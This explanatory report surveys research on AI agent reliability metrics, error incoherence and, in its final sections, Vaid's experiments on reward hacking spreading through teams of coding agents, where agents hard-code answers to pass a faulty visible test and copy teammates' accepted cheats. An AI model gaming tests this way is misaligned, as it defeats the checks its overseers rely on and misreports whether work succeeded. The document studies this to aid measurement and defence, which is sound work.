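An agent can succeed in two runs by different routes, which makes it harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes in two ways. The first measures the difference in how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. They subtract each result from 1, so higher scores mean more similar routes. If an agent searches, reads and then pays in one run, but reads, searches and then pays in another, the first score is 1 and the second is 0.33.

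Agents scored higher for consistency in the frequency of their actions than in the order, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in the order. Part of this gap is built into the formulas, because runs that use different actions must also have different sequences, and the score for order can never exceed the score for frequency.

Another score measures how much the use of resources such as time and computing varies between runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the power of minus that average. An average ratio of 25% gives a score of 0.78.

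To measure robustness, they divide the success rate under changed conditions by the original success rate and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.90. Like the net delta between two versions of a model, this ratio hides changes on individual tasks that cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this by comparing conditions task by task. It applies McNemar's test to tasks that switch between being consistently solved and not, and a second test to changes in each task's number of successes.

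Most agents scored nearly perfectly on handling tool failures, but the test was mild. The researchers simulated a fault, such as a timeout, in 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent has to handle.

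Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some models did much worse on these, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread instruction in τ-bench can lead to only a few possible actions, whereas in GAIA it can send the agent off on a different search.

To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. The main score is 1 minus the Brier score, here the average squared error of that confidence. This score depends partly on capability. An agent that reports its overall success rate as its confidence on every task doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures, but it scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The AUROC of an agent's reported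 confidence is a better test of whether it recognises its failures. On τ-bench this was 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5, where guessing gives 0.5.

### What improved with newer models

Success rates rose steadily over the two years of releases, but the reliability measures did not all follow:

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Modest and uneven |
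| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Recognising own failures | Better on τ-bench, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Handling tool failures and format changes | Already near the maximum |
| Handling reworded instructions | Modest gains, large differences between models |
| Breaking rules | Clearly less often |

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Results on one benchmark are therefore a poor guide to results on the other. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to the tracker's summary.

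Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Another explanation, based on the formula, is that weaker models fail more tasks on every run. Counting only tasks that an agent solves at least once, as in the Sonnet example, would help separate these explanations, but with few runs it would miss some tasks that the agent can solve only occasionally.

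One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. The researchers recommend leaving out the scores that conflict with an application's purpose.

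### The composite score and rare severe failures

Rabanser and colleagues calculate one reliability score by averaging an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.70 and GPT-5.2 gets 0.81. These scores are fairly close, even though Haiku succeeded a third as often and broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. Haiku scored 0.74 for consistency, 0.38 for predictability and 0.98 for robustness, so its high score for withstanding mild disruptions offsets its low score for recognising its own failures. The researchers advise users to look at the separate scores and adjust the weights to suit their application.

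They keep safety out of the composite because averaging would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent with a composite of 0.80 that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99, so including safety as a fourth equal part would raise its composite to 0.85.

But the safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that deletes a database in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as one that makes a low-severity mistake in 4% of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench. Again assuming three runs per task, it broke a rule in 5 of 78 runs, with an average severity of 0.6. The number of high-severity violations, with a description of each, would be more useful than the score. In these tests, the most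 common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

GPT-4o rated the severity of failures and can misjudge it. The samples are also small. If an agent had no severe failures in 78 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. Three runs of the same 26 tasks give less information than runs of 78 different tasks, so the actual upper limit is higher. Showing that severe failures occur less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 independent runs without one.

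Minimum requirements are another way to stop a good average from outweighing a dangerous fault. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent at a bank have a profile stating what it may do, under which conditions and with what controls. An agent that fails a safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance. A change to an agent's model or tools can also invalidate its profile.

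### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Knowing that an agent fails is more useful if we also know whether it fails the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average output is from the right answer, and variance is how much its outputs differ from that average. The researchers average over repeated runs of one model, in some tests with different worked examples in the prompt, whereas classical statistics averages over retrained models. They define incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors all come from variation between runs.

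When results are pass-or-fail and a run passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence on a single test is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or p. Over many tests, it is the chance that a test failed on one run would be passed on another. Hägele and colleagues use this form for SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software and automated tests check the result.

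Of the four invented agents above, the two with fixed results have an incoherence of 0, including the one that always fails. The agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.5, and the one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.9. The best agent has the highest incoherence because nearly all its failures would disappear on a second attempt.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They used SWE-bench, the GPQA and MMLU exams, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

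Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length and found much higher incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was nearly the same in both. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one, so longer runs would end in more varied answers whichever model produced them. The experiment doesn't settle why longer runs are more incoherent.

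Raising the limit on reasoning length in the models' settings, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the task was. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. The larger of these models made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were more incoherent.

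Some of this follows from how incoherence is defined. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it 30% of the time goes from an incoherence of 0 to 0.3, because its behaviour now varies between failure and success.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM replies that their measure of incoherence can't support this because it is a ratio. By that measure, a model with a tiny error can be highly incoherent and still pursue a goal very effectively, while a rock that does nothing is perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Hägele's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications,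 and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

Their test of ensembling is less controversial. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. For example, suppose bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16:

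| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 11% |

Averaging removes most of the error here, but the remaining error is mostly systematic. Averaging is also hard to apply to agents. A developer can average 32 answers to a question, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file usually can't start over. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible actions may make ensembling impractical. An agent can still compare several proposed actions before carrying one out.

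### When agents copy one another

The measures so far treat runs as separate, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how this affects cheating. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

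When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A separate experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

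Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that a recorded cheat both signals that cheating is allowed and shows how to do it, so rejecting it removes the permission but leaves working code for others to copy.

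Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's other models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

To see how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every round and 64 to submit honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

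Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams with a cheat on record, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before code is accepted.

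Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. When both problems were part of one conversation, the cheating rate on the second was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### Why the overall rate and independence both mislead

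An overall cheating rate mixes agents that have seen a cheat with agents that haven't. If 10% of agents have a cheating neighbour, the rates from the networks give an overall rate of 0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 2%, or 6%. If 70% have one, the overall rate is 31%. The agents respond to their neighbours in the same way in both cases, so someone comparing only the overall rates could wrongly conclude that one group was five times as dishonest as the other.

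Seeing a cheat doesn't explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, because after the first round it was no longer random which agents had a cheating neighbour. Some problems may also have made all the agents in a neighbourhood more likely to cheat. The experiments in which Vaid chose what agents saw are better evidence of cause.

Assuming that agents act independently is an even bigger mistake. Suppose a developer tests agents alone, finds that 7% cheat, and puts 16 of them in a team. If they acted independently, about one would cheat in each round, and the chance of eight or more cheating in the same round would be about four in a million. But there is a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round. In the next round, 94% of the agents that see a record of that cheat being accepted can be expected to cheat, compared with 4% of agents that see a record of only honest work.

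| | Cheating in round one | Some cheat on record | Expected cheating in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 7% | Irrelevant | 7% |
| Team of 4 | 7% | 25% | 27% |
| Team of 16 | 7% | 69% | 66% |

These figures combine two of Vaid's experiments, so they are only an illustration, but they show why results from testing agents individually don't carry over to teams. The average of about 66% cheating in a team of 16 is also misleading, because in most such teams nearly every member would cheat and in the rest hardly any would.

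Dependence between agents also widens the error bars. If the results of any two agents in a network have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula for the effective number of votes, 191 agents are equivalent to 191 / (1 + 190 × 0.1), or about 10 independent ones. Measuring how often cheating takes over a network therefore requires running many networks and reporting the result for each, along with the cheating rates of agents that had and had not seen a cheat.
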